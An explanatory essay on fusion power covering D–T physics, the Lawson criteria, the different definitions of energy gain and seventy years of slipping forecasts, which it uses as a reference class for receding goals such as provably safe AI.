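# Fusion energy as a reference class for technical goals that keep receding

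## What fusion power requires and what a receding goal is

Fusion power is the proposed generation of electricity from the energy that light atomic nuclei release when they merge into heavier ones. Physicists have tried to reproduce this process, which powers the Sun, on Earth since the 1930s. Their machines have improved greatly, but no fusion plant has ever supplied a grid. In *Nuclear fusion*, Windridge (2018) wrote of the "old stigma" that fusion is always 30 years away. A questioner at a UK parliamentary hearing put the figure at 20 years and said it had been 20 "for many years". This record makes fusion a natural comparison for other technical goals that experts keep expecting to reach but don't, which may include AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

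### The reaction

Most fusion projects plan to use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, as fuel. An ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton; deuterium has one neutron as well, and tritium has two. In the D–T reaction, a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse to produce a helium nucleus and a free neutron. These products weigh slightly less than the original pair, and the missing mass appears as energy according to E = mc², as Tammy Ma of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

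Each reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times the energy a carbon atom gives off when it burns. That is still only about three trillionths of a joule, so a plant producing a gigawatt of fusion heat would need some 350 billion billion reactions every second.

The helium nucleus gets 3.5 MeV of the energy and the neutron gets 14.1 MeV (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021, *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*). The helium nucleus is electrically charged, so it can stay in the fuel, collide with other particles and keep them hot. The neutron has no charge and flies straight out with four fifths of the energy. A power plant has to catch the neutron in the structure around the fuel and use the resulting heat, typically to drive a steam turbine.

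The fuel has to be hot because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. Only fast-moving nuclei get close enough to fuse, and particles in a gas move faster on average as it gets hotter. At temperatures well below those needed for fusion, electrons separate from their nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma.

Radiation sets a lower limit on the temperature a fusion plasma needs. The plasma loses energy as X-rays while the helium nuclei heat it from within. Both rates rise with the square of the density, so whether heating exceeds radiation loss depends on the temperature and not on how much fuel is packed in. Physicists give this temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius. In a perfectly insulated plasma of D–T fuel, the two rates are equal at 4.3 keV, or roughly 50 million degrees. Real plasmas also leak heat in other ways, so designers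 aim higher. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) puts the useful range for D–T at about 10 to 30 keV, which is 120 to 350 million degrees and many times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Other fuels need higher temperatures, so most of the field has settled on D–T. Hydrogen and boron, for example, would fuse without producing damaging neutrons, but only at much higher temperatures.

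### Two ways to hold a plasma

In 1955 J. D. Lawson worked out that a useful fusion system needs enough density and enough time before the energy escapes, as well as a high enough temperature. Researchers often multiply these three quantities into a single score, the triple product. Within limits, more density can make up for less time and vice versa, but a higher temperature cannot make up for a lack of either. Designers can therefore hold a thin plasma for a fairly long time or a very dense one for an instant, and the two main branches of fusion research take these two approaches.

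Magnetic confinement, the slow option, works because charged particles spiral along magnetic field lines. A suitably shaped field can therefore keep a plasma away from the walls, which would cool it on contact. The best-performing device of this kind is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel wrapped in magnetic coils. The coils make a field that runs around the ring, and an electric current through the plasma adds a second field that stops particles from drifting outwards. Operators then heat the plasma with radio waves or beams of neutral atoms. A stellarator is also a ring, but its twisted external coils produce the entire confining field, so it needs no large current in the plasma.

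ST40, a small tokamak belonging to the British company Tokamak Energy, reached a temperature of 9.6 keV with a plasma several hundred thousand times thinner than air. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that the plasma held about 24.5 kilojoules of heat while absorbing about 2 megawatts of heating. Dividing the heat by the heating power gives an energy confinement time of about 12 thousandths of a second, which is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat at the current rate.

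Inertial confinement is the fast option, in which only the fuel's own inertia holds it together. The largest machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore in California, which the United States built mainly for nuclear weapons research. Its 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat the inside until it emits X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a fuel capsule, and the recoil crushes the rest inwards, so that the fuel fuses in the billionths of a second before it flies apart. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that John Nuckolls, who had the idea about sixty years ago, expected it to take around 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took two million.

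There are hybrids too. The Canadian company General Fusion, for instance, holds a plasma in a magnetic field and then squeezes it from outside.

### From breakeven to a business

People who announce that fusion "works" can mean at least four different things, and decades may separate them.

The least demanding milestone is scientific breakeven, when fusion releases more energy than the heating system delivers to the fuel. The ratio of the two is the scientific gain, Q, which is above 1 at breakeven. Q counts only the energy delivered to the plasma or fuel target as input, so it excludes the electricity that runs the lasers or magnets. *Fourth step on the path to fusion energy*, an explainer from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that is building a tokamak, compares this with measuring only the heat that enters a pot of water and ignoring what the stove wastes. There is a case for defining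 breakeven this way, since plasma physicists and laser engineers work on separate problems, but it also makes the result easy to misread.

Next comes net electricity, where a meter at the plant's boundary shows more power going out than coming in. Some simple arithmetic shows how far this can be from breakeven. For every unit of heating, the plasma gives back Q + 1 units, because the heating energy comes out again along with the fusion energy. Let *h* be the share of the heating system's electricity that actually reaches the fuel, and *e* the share of the recovered heat that the turbines convert to electricity. Then the plant comes out ahead only if

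*h* × *e* × (Q + 1) > 1.

A steam cycle converts about 40 per cent of heat into electricity. At that rate, a plant can export electricity only if Q exceeds 4 with a heating system that is 50 per cent efficient, or about 250 with lasers that are 1 per cent efficient. Pumps, magnet cooling and lighting raise the requirement further, and Wurzel and Hsu suggest that practical plants will probably need a Q of at least 20 with magnets and at least 100 with lasers. A plant with nearly perfect equipment could in principle export electricity at a Q below 1, as Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Fifth step on the path to fusion energy* points out, but almost all developers aim well above that.

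A demonstration plant has to produce net electricity for long enough to be informative. The US National Academies set a modest threshold for a pilot plant of 50 megawatts of net electricity for three hours. A fuller demonstration would run for months, make its own tritium and show that operators can repair the machine. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, is not a demonstration plant despite its size, because it will not generate electricity. Its designers intend it as an experimental step between research machines and power plants.

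The last step is a commercial plant, which sells electricity at a price that competes with other sources. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, insists on distinguishing it from the previous step, a pilot plant that makes net electricity. In TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), he is confident that a pilot plant could do this by the late 2030s, but he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and a commercial reactor to arrive around mid-century.

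| Rung | Test | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific breakeven | More fusion energy than heating energy (Q above 1) | NIF, since December 2022; no magnetic machine |
| Net electricity | More electricity out of the plant than in | No machine |
| Demonstration plant | Sustained net output, with fuel supply and repair | No machine |
| Commercial plant | Electricity at a competitive price | No machine |

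NIF reached scientific breakeven on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Its record, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) dates to 7 April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08, a Q of 4.13. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) says the 2022 shot used about 300 megajoules of electricity, while TechSpot says about 422. On either figure, the fusion energy was roughly 1 per cent of the electricity used. *A Public Path to Building a Star on Earth* (Ford, 2024) likewise put NIF's output two orders of magnitude short of commercial breakeven, and the later record is still far from closing that gap.

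No tokamak has reached a Q of 1. The Joint European Torus in Britain came closest, with a little over 0.6 in 1997. The next serious attempt is SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is assembling in Massachusetts. In August, Shankland (2026) said on the company's behalf in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months".

### Late, abandoned and receding goals

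A receding goal is a fixed goal whose date, as predicted by well-informed people, moves later as time passes. If work is on schedule, the predicted date stays the same and the remaining time falls by one year each year. If the date slips by less than a year each year, the remaining time still shrinks, but more slowly. If it slips by exactly a year each year, the remaining time never changes, as in the saying that fusion is always 30 years away. If it slips by more than a year each year, the remaining time grows.

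A receding goal may still be reached. If a goal is 30 years away and its expected date slips by six months every year, it will be reached after 60 years. A long run of disappointment doesn't show that a goal is out of reach, either. In 2018 Windridge reported that NIF's latest energy output was less than a thirtieth of what ignition required, and NIF achieved ignition four years later.

A single delay is not enough to call a goal receding. SPARC was originally scheduled to run in 2025, and by October 2026 the company building it hoped for a first plasma in 2027, according to MindLounge. Big, complicated machines are often delayed like this, and one delay is weak evidence that another will follow. The same caution applies to Helion, an American fusion start-up that aims to supply Microsoft with electricity in 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported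 in September that the company was hedging on its timeline. To call either goal receding, one would want a series of target dates, each set with knowledge of the previous miss.

An abandoned goal no longer has a target date. European researchers once planned a large tokamak called the Next European Torus, then dropped it. That ended one route to fusion power, but researchers continued to pursue the larger goal with other machines. A record that includes only surviving projects will therefore miss some failures, while counting every cancelled machine as a failure of fusion will overstate them.

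A similar problem arises when a goal changes but keeps its name. Cowley's dates for a pilot plant and a commercial plant are more than a decade apart, and a headline writer could call either one the arrival of fusion power. Anyone who compares an old forecast of commercial electricity with a new forecast of a pilot plant will underestimate the slippage.

### Reasoning from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to help predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 3 of 20 comparable projects finished on time, the base rate for finishing on time is 15 per cent, and a forecaster might start from that figure before considering the details of a new project.

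The hard part is choosing the reference class, because fusion is a physics programme, an energy technology and a series of very large construction projects, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in each. It is also easy to bias the answer by accident. A class of goals that are still receding today has a success rate of zero, because it excludes every goal that has been reached. A fair class must be defined by features that people could see before they knew the outcome.

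Fusion is only one case, so it can't provide a useful base rate, but the causes of its delays can still be informative. If its target dates slipped because governments spent too little, a well-funded programme has less reason to expect similar delays than if they slipped because each solved problem exposed a harder one.

Much of the argument depends on proxy measures, which people track because they are easier to measure than the payoff itself. One is plasma temperature. In October 2026 General Fusion announced a "world first" of 1.1 keV, but the record applied only to machines that compress plasma slowly, and large tokamaks routinely run ten times hotter. The triple product is a much better proxy, but Wurzel and Hsu warn against relying on it too heavily. They treat energy gain as one of three equally important axes, alongside economics and social acceptance. They also note that most private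 fusion companies have picked designs with weaker plasma results so far because they expect such plants to be easier to sell. A proxy can therefore improve for decades while the payoff stays distant, and a sensible project may choose a design that scores badly on it.

Two lines of AI safety research can be compared with fusion. Provable-safety programmes aim to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safe behaviour, relative to a stated model and a formal definition of acceptable outcomes. World-model programmes base safety on an explicit model of the world that people or software can use to predict and check the effects of an AI system's actions. In both, researchers can make real progress for years, producing theorems, tools and small demonstrations, before anyone has a guarantee that covers a powerful system acting in the open world.

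## Seventy years of predicted dates

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the first famous forecast of fusion power in August 1955, while presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" within two decades. He argued that no known physics ruled it out and noted that less than fifteen years had passed since the first fission reactor. His words appear in a commemorative booklet from the IAEA (2008), the UN's nuclear agency.

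It isn't clear what would have fulfilled Bhabha's forecast. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported it as useful electric power by 1975, and Bhabha told the press that he was being conservative. The IAEA has since argued that he was right "in some sense", because within twenty years tokamaks had confined a plasma at 1 keV and produced neutrons. That reading is generous, since Bhabha also said the method would solve the world's energy problem forever. According to an anecdote in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, reporters at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, asked him how long it would take now, and he answered "twenty minus two", which would have moved his date by only a year, to 1976.

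### The ZETA announcement

In January 1958 British fusion research seemed far ahead of schedule. ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory, squeezed a deuterium plasma with a strong electric current and held it for thousandths of a second, about a thousand times longer than earlier machines had. It gave off neutrons, which deuterium nuclei can release when they fuse. John Cockcroft, who headed British nuclear research, told 400 reporters that nobody had proved that the neutrons came from the plasma's heat. When they pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that fusion was the source, and the next day's newspapers hailed the machine as a British sun. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), the American fusion pioneer Lyman Spitzer pointed out that the results contradicted theory. Less than four months after the press conference, the Harwell team conceded that the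 neutrons came from instabilities in the plasma.

Cockcroft was more careful about dates. In Time's *Toward H-Power*, he said that fusion power was at least 10 years away and might be 50, with "twenty plus" the most reasonable guess. R. A. Butler, answering for the prime minister in the House of Commons, was more optimistic. Hansard's *Controlled Thermonuclear Reactions* records him suggesting that Cockcroft had perhaps been too modest about the number of years, but also refusing to change any investment plans.

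That September, after the retraction, Cockcroft summed up the second Geneva conference. He agreed with Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA team, that breakeven might take ten years. He thought it would then take at least another ten to find out whether an economic power station was practicable. The total was still about twenty years, but that was now the time needed to find this out rather than to achieve fusion power. The IAEA booklet also includes an internal memo from the same month, in which a deputy director of the agency wrote that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the current approaches worked at all.

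### Dates with conditions attached

Later forecasters usually said what had to happen before fusion could supply power. In February 1968, David Rose, an American fusion researcher, told Science News that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003. Temming revisited Rose's forecast for the magazine half a century later in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*.

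Richard Post, who worked on magnetic confinement at Livermore, was more optimistic. In *Fusion*, Post (1971) expected the first applications in the 1980s, provided the next five years of confinement experiments went well and budgets grew. He called his predictions those of an optimist, "but I hope not those of a fool".

The US Congress's *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* made it a national goal to operate a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century", with a smaller engineering device running by 1990. The plant did not have to compete on price. Congress also wanted funding to double within seven years. The 1990 date was a compromise. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program*, the Department of Energy had considered an earlier bill's 1987 deadline for a test facility unrealistically ambitious and opposed the bill, but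 thought 1990 was reasonable.

The plan lasted less than three years. In April 1983 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* that the department no longer intended to build either machine. The department blamed the budget, which was 24 per cent below the level in the act.

The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990), a panel of government advisers, proposed new target dates of 2025 for a demonstration plant and 2040 for a commercial one. The Department of Energy adopted both dates, according to the *Report of the 1992 EPRI Fusion Panel*. The committee had assumed that annual funding would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million that year. The department's advisers then drew up a restructured programme with no target date for a demonstration plant, according to Dean's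 *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research*.

Forecasts like these are hard to score. If someone promises a plant by 2000 provided that funding doubles, and funding falls, the forecast has not strictly failed. Whether more money would have produced the plant is a separate dispute. But anyone planning around the date would have been just as disappointed, and by 1990 forecasters had good reason to predict the budget too.

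Some people were much more cautious. Lord Marshall, a former chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, told the House of Lords in 1985 that no machine would produce net electricity until "well into the next century". He expected fusion to meet its technical targets one by one and then fail to be economic, according to Hansard (1985). In a written answer in Hansard (1988), a British energy minister said that commercial fusion was unlikely before the middle of the next century. That forecast has held up so far, and Steven Cowley, the Princeton laboratory director, still expects a commercial reactor around mid-century. "Unlikely before 2050" is easier to get right than "by 2050" because it allows any later date. Even so, quoting only the optimists exaggerates how far informed opinion has moved.

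### The joke

The saying that fusion is always 30 years away is newer than the field, and the number has changed. In September 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US scientists see 'takeoff' for fusion power in 10 years* described fusion as a field "where the payoff seems always to lie 20 years in the future". Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, quote a 1986 panel discussion at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which commercial fusion "always seems to be 25 or 30 years away".

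The familiar wording was in print by 1990. Popik found it in a BusinessWeek article that quotes the physicist Robert Park, as described in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*. Park presented it as something people had been saying and added that fusion now seemed to be 60 years away. Popik traces the structure to an older joke that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. By 2010 Cowley, then head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, was repeating the fusion version on American radio.

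### The arithmetic of a moving date

The joke that fusion is always 30 years away can be checked. If someone says in year *y* that fusion is *D* years away, the predicted date is *y* + *D*. Across a series of such statements about the same event, the slope of *D* against *y* is the yearly change in the stated wait. It is −1 if the predicted date stays fixed, 0 if fusion is always 30 years away, and +1 if the wait grows by a year every year. The predicted date moves by 1 + slope years per year. The American goal of a demonstration plant was 20 years away in 1980 and 35 years away in 1990, a slope of +1.5, so the predicted date moved two and a half years later for every year that passed.

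| Stated in | By | Event | Years away | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Method for controlled fusion | 20 | 1975 |
| 1958 (January) | Cockcroft | Fusion power | "Twenty plus" | 1978 or later |
| 1968 | Rose | Power on the grid | 25–35 | 1993–2003 |
| 1971 | Post | First applications | 9–18 | 1980s |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | 20 | 2000 |
| 1990 | US advisory committee | Demonstration plant | 35 | 2025 |
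| 1990 | US advisory committee | Commercial plant | 50 | 2040 |

Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field, thinks the usual joke is too optimistic. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) writes that when the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away; at 20 years it was 20 years away, and so on. The predicted wait therefore grows by one year each year, a slope of +1. For a programme that began in 1951, as the American one did, the rule predicts a reactor in 2009 if applied in 1980 and in 2029 if applied in 1990, roughly in line with the official dates. It fits recent forecasts badly, though. In 2022 the rule would have put the reactor 71 years away, while Turchi himself estimated that a commercially viable one "could be more than 50" years away.

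Turchi also gives a counterexample to the pessimistic reading of his rule. Engineers used to tell the same 30-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. He suspects that forecasts made while a technology is still exploratory reflect enthusiasm more than evidence. Electric thrusters got past that stage because engineers could test new versions quickly and often. Useful fusion experiments may be too big and expensive for that, which is why he sees some hope in start-ups with smaller machines.

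### Forty-five texts

A handful of famous forecasts is not enough to establish the slope. Takeda, Keeley and Managi tried to measure it by collecting 45 texts from 1985 to 2022 that mention how far away fusion is. They sorted the estimates into two groups, one for the first demonstration plant (or its equivalent) and one for the first commercial plant. They used the midpoint when a text gave a range, then fitted a line to each group.

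The straight lines have slopes of −0.25 for demonstration plants and −0.43 for commercial plants. Each decade, the stated wait fell by about 2.5 years for a demonstration plant and 4.3 years for a commercial one, so the predicted dates slipped by about 7.5 and 5.7 years. The paper swaps the two slopes in one sentence, but refitting its listed figures confirms the order given here.

Neither slope is statistically significant. The p-value is 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial plants, meaning that if there were no trend, chance would produce slopes at least this steep about one time in five or six. The lines explain only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation. They also make no sense as forecasts, because extending them until the wait reaches zero puts the first commercial plant around 2100, before the first demonstration plant around 2105.

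Curves fit much better. They explain 34 per cent of the variation for demonstration plants and 45 per cent for commercial ones, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Both rise and then fall. Pessimism about commercial fusion peaked in 2001, at 53 years away, and pessimism about a demonstration plant peaked in 2006, at 29. Takeda and colleagues summarise the demonstration curve by decade, and adding each distance to its year gives the predicted dates:

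| Year | Years away | Predicted date | Slope over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | +0.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | −0.05 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | −1.0 |

If the curve is right, Turchi's version of the joke roughly fits the decade to 2003, and the usual version fits the decade after it. Since then the predicted date has stayed at about 2041, as it would for a project on schedule. Takeda and colleagues go a little further and describe progress as accelerating.

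The data are too weak to support that much. The biggest problem is that about a dozen of the 45 texts repeat some version of the joke that "fusion is always X years away", and the study counts X as a forecast. The study's defence is that a writer who repeats the joke chooses which number to repeat, so the number reflects the writer's own expectations. That is not always true. A 2011 book by the physicist Francis Chen was counted as a prediction of 50 years, although the study's table describes it as an attempt "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away".

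This matters most for commercial plants, where the joke accounts for 11 of the 26 figures. A straight line through the other 15 has a slope of about −0.6, although with so few points the p-value is still about 0.2. So the jokes probably made expectations look more static than they were. The remaining figures also tend to be highest in the early 2000s, so the rise and fall doesn't depend on the jokes alone. But the jokes reinforce it, because the number of years in the popular version went from 25 or 30 in the 1980s to 50 around the turn of the century, and back down to 40 and 30.

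Another weakness, which the authors admit, is that they had no systematic way of finding every relevant text. Their search phrases included "always years", which is likely to turn up jokes about fusion. The texts range from official roadmaps to a news magazine, so "scientists' expectations" is a loose description of the result. There are also smaller errors. One article supplies two different figures for commercial fusion, 70 years and 50 years. The authors also counted a date for a burning plasma, in which fusion supplies much of the plasma's heating, as a date for a demonstration plant.

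The early part of the demonstration curve is especially fragile because only one text in that group dates from before 2000, a 1989 report stating that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The past tense suggests its author may have been recalling an older hope. Without that text, there would be little evidence that people in the early 1990s expected a demonstration plant by 2012, and the steep slippage of the following decade would also be in doubt.

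The more recent part has more data, with 13 demonstration figures from 2016 onwards, but the sources changed along with the numbers. Private companies barely feature in the older texts but supply some of the shortest estimates in the newer ones. A fall in the average could therefore mean that the same kind of expert became more hopeful, or that more hopeful people joined the sample. Takeda and colleagues can't separate the two, and they say their data don't show whether private companies caused the new optimism or benefited from it.

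### Targets and forecasts now

Several of the national targets in the same collection are around 2040. The British government aims to complete its STEP plant in 2040, and in 2021 the US National Academies proposed a pilot plant that would be running by then. European planners set later dates, aiming in their 2012 roadmap for fusion electricity by 2050. By 2019 they expected to start up a demonstration plant in the 2050s. Most private companies name dates in the 2030s.

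In 1980, the American date for a demonstration plant was 20 years away, and in 2021 the date for a pilot plant was 19 years away. The date moved back 40 years in 41 years, so the time remaining barely changed. Even this comparison overstates the programme's progress, because the 1980 act called for a plant large enough for engineers to extrapolate every component to commercial size, whereas the National Academies asked much less of their pilot plant.

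Experts who gave forecasts in 2026 disagreed widely. Cowley is confident that a pilot plant could make net electricity by the late 2030s. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*, published in May, Carlos Romero Talamás expects that within about 10 years a machine will produce more energy than all its equipment consumes, with large-scale deployment to follow. He founded a fusion start-up, Terra Fusion, and blames past delays mainly on a lack of money. Tammy Ma of Livermore said only that fusion is worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five", which means between 2036 and 2076, and that funding would shorten the wait. None of them put a probability on a date, so it will be hard to judge later how accurate they were.

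Shutaro Takeda, co-founder of the fusion engineering company Kyoto Fusioneering, told Gizmodo that scientists "now believe" fusion is 17.8 years away. That figure dates from 2023, when it put the first plant in 2041. Counting from 2026 would put it in 2044, even though no one has revised the estimate. Takeda also asked 4,000 members of the Japanese public when fusion would first generate electricity. The most common answer was within 10 years, given by 27 per cent. He worries that people will expect fusion before there is an industry ready to build it.

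## The case that fusion has advanced: the triple product and energy gain

Fusion plasmas kept improving while the forecast date of fusion power slipped. In 1957 ZETA, a British machine, had a triple product (density times temperature times energy confinement time) of about 9 × 10¹⁴ keV s per cubic metre. In the 1990s TFTR, an American tokamak at Princeton, reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, almost 900,000 times as much. Wurzel and Hsu, who compiled both figures from published results, describe "tremendous scientific progress" since Lawson's report of 1955. On this view, people who joke that fusion is always 30 years away judge it by the missed dates and overlook the progress in the physics.

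### The Lawson condition

A D–T plasma reaches ignition when its helium nuclei supply at least as much heat as it loses, so it can stay hot without external heating. Ignition depends on one source of heat and two losses, all measured here per cubic metre of plasma.

Fusion heats the plasma. If a cubic metre of plasma contains *n* fuel nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, then ¼*n*²*R* reactions happen in it each second, where the reactivity *R* depends only on the temperature. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus, which passes its energy *E* of 3,500 keV to the plasma.

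One loss is X-ray radiation, which removes *Cn*²√*T* each second, where *T* is the temperature in keV and *C* is a constant. The other is heat leaking out to the walls. The plasma holds 3*nT* of heat, because each nucleus and its accompanying electron carry 1.5*T* apiece on average. If the energy confinement time is τ, that heat leaks away at a rate of 3*nT*/τ. The plasma therefore ignites if

¼*n*²*RE* ≥ *Cn*²√*T* + 3*nT*/τ.

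Dividing by *n*² and rearranging gives a minimum value for *n*τ, and multiplying that by *T* gives a minimum for the triple product:

*nT*τ ≥ 3*T*² / (¼*RE* − *C*√*T*).

At 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees, the reactivity is roughly 2.74 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, which makes the heating term ¼*RE* equal to 2.40 × 10⁻¹⁹. Subtracting the radiation term, 0.13 × 10⁻¹⁹, leaves 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁹. Since 3*T*² is 675, the triple product has to be at least 675 ÷ (2.27 × 10⁻¹⁹), or about 3 × 10²¹ keV s per cubic metre. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a typical density for a large tokamak, would have to hold its heat for two seconds.

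This is close to the temperature at which ignition requires the lowest triple product. Wurzel and Hsu put that minimum at 2.9 × 10²¹, at 14 keV. Reactivity falls steeply in a cooler plasma and rises more slowly than *T*² in a hotter one, so both need a higher triple product.

A plasma with outside heating can sustain fusion at a triple product below the ignition value. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of the fusion energy, so at a gain of *Q* they supply a share *Q*/(*Q* + 5) of all the heating. If radiation is small, the triple product needed for that gain is the same share of the ignition value. Breakeven therefore needs about a sixth of the ignition value, and a *Q* of 10 needs two thirds. Near ignition, gain rises steeply with the triple product. An increase of 50 per cent takes a plasma from a *Q* of 10 to ignition, where *Q* has no upper limit because the outside heating can be switched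 off.

Lawson's standard was less demanding than ignition. He asked when a reactor would be "useful", assuming that a third of its energy output could be converted to a useful form. At a gain of 2, each unit of heating yields three units of output, the original unit plus two from fusion, and a third of that is enough to supply the heating. Wurzel and Hsu prefer to speak of Lawson's criteria in the plural, because the temperature and the product *n*τ are separate requirements, and they advise stating which goal the criteria are for.

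The calculation also assumes a pure plasma with uniform temperature and density. Real plasmas are hottest in the middle and contain impurities that radiate heat away, so the values at the centre need to be higher. For a realistic tokamak, Wurzel and Hsu put breakeven at a triple product of roughly 10²¹, about twice the ideal figure.

### Four ways to count gain

Fusion researchers use several versions of *Q*, which differ mainly in what they count as input. Wurzel and Hsu distinguish four:

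- Fuel gain is the fusion power divided by the heating power that the fuel absorbs.
- Scientific gain, the usual *Q*, also counts the heating power that the fuel fails to absorb.
- Wall-plug gain is the fusion power divided by the electrical power that the machine draws to produce and heat the plasma.
- Engineering gain is the electrical power a plant exports divided by the electrical power it feeds back into its own machinery. A plant breaks even on this measure at zero, whereas the break-even value for the other three is 1.

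Ignoring its other uses of electricity, a magnetic machine might draw 100 megawatts for heating. With the efficiencies that Wurzel and Hsu consider typical, 70 megawatts reach the plasma and the fuel absorbs 63. If the plasma then produces 120 megawatts of fusion power, the fuel gain is 1.9, the scientific gain 1.7 and the wall-plug gain 1.2. The plant can recover 190 megawatts of heat, which is the fusion power plus the 70 megawatts of heating. But at 40 per cent efficiency its turbines turn this into only 76 megawatts of electricity, which is not enough to run the heating system. The engineering gain is therefore −0.24.

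The same machine would pass the four break-even points at different levels of fusion power:

| Measure | Fusion power at breakeven (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| Fuel gain | 63 |
| Scientific gain | 70 |
| Wall-plug gain | 100 |
| Engineering gain | 180 |

At 65 megawatts, for example, it would pass the first but fail the second. A plant that sells electricity needs far more than any of these. Wurzel and Hsu suggest, as a rule of thumb, a wall-plug gain of at least 10, which here means 1,000 megawatts of fusion power.

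The gaps are much wider for lasers. For a design like NIF's, Wurzel and Hsu assume that a future plant's lasers could turn 10 per cent of their electricity into light, and that the fuel would absorb less than 1 per cent of the light's energy. With 100 megajoules of electricity, the lasers would produce 10 megajoules of light, and the fuel would absorb about 0.09 megajoules. The fuel would need to release 0.09 megajoules for a fuel gain of 1 and 10 megajoules for a scientific gain of 1.

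Fuel gain can be much higher than scientific gain. In 2021, researchers using the OMEGA laser at the University of Rochester got more fusion energy out of a capsule than there was heat in its hot centre, which is a form of fuel gain. But the capsule released only about 870 joules of fusion energy from 30,000 joules of laser light, a scientific gain of about 0.03.

Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first flight, for a wall-plug gain of 1, which no machine has reached.

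### From ZETA to TFTR

Wurzel and Hsu updated their collection in 2025. These are some of the best magnetic results in it, with the temperature of the nuclei at the centre of the plasma:

| Year | Machine | Temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | ZETA (Britain) | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1976 | PLT (United States) | 1.5 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
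| 1984 | Alcator C (United States) | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | Joint European Torus | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR (United States) | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The text of the 2025 update dates TFTR's record to 1996, but its data table gives 17 February 1995.

Progress was fast but uneven. Between T-3 and Alcator C, the best tokamak result rose 6,000-fold in 15 years, doubling about every 14 months. Over the next 11 years it rose less than sevenfold, doubling about every four years. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's figure since. Wurzel and Hsu see the same pattern across fusion designs, with rapid gains early on and a slowdown as a design approaches breakeven. They report that researchers commonly attribute the slowdown to the cost of the machines needed for the next step ($3.5 billion for NIF and more than $25 billion for ITER).

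Much of the improvement came before physicists could explain it. In 1982 researchers found that a tokamak plasma suddenly becomes calmer and holds its heat better once the heating passes a threshold. They called this state H-mode, for high confinement, and later machines relied on it heavily. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that nobody could reliably predict the threshold until a Swiss team published a model in November 2026.

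Designers extrapolated from experiments. In *JET Experiments in Deuterium-Tritium*, Keilhacker and Watkins (1998) acknowledged that no theory explained how well the standard form of H-mode holds heat, and compared their approach to testing models in a wind tunnel. The machines kept improving, which supports the case for progress, but each larger machine was also partly a test of whether the old trends would continue.

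### JET in 1997

Most fusion experiments run on pure deuterium, because tritium is radioactive and scarce. TFTR and the Joint European Torus (JET) are the main exceptions. TFTR produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power in the mid-1990s, at a *Q* of 0.27. In the autumn of 1997, JET produced 16.1 megawatts with 25.7 megawatts of heating.

People often give JET's record *Q* as 0.67, as Fusion Energy Base does in *JET (Joint European Torus)*. The JET team's own paper, *High Fusion Performance from Deuterium-Tritium Plasmas in JET* (Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues, 1998), lists slightly lower values of 0.62 for the pulse with the most fusion power and 0.64 for another pulse in the same series.

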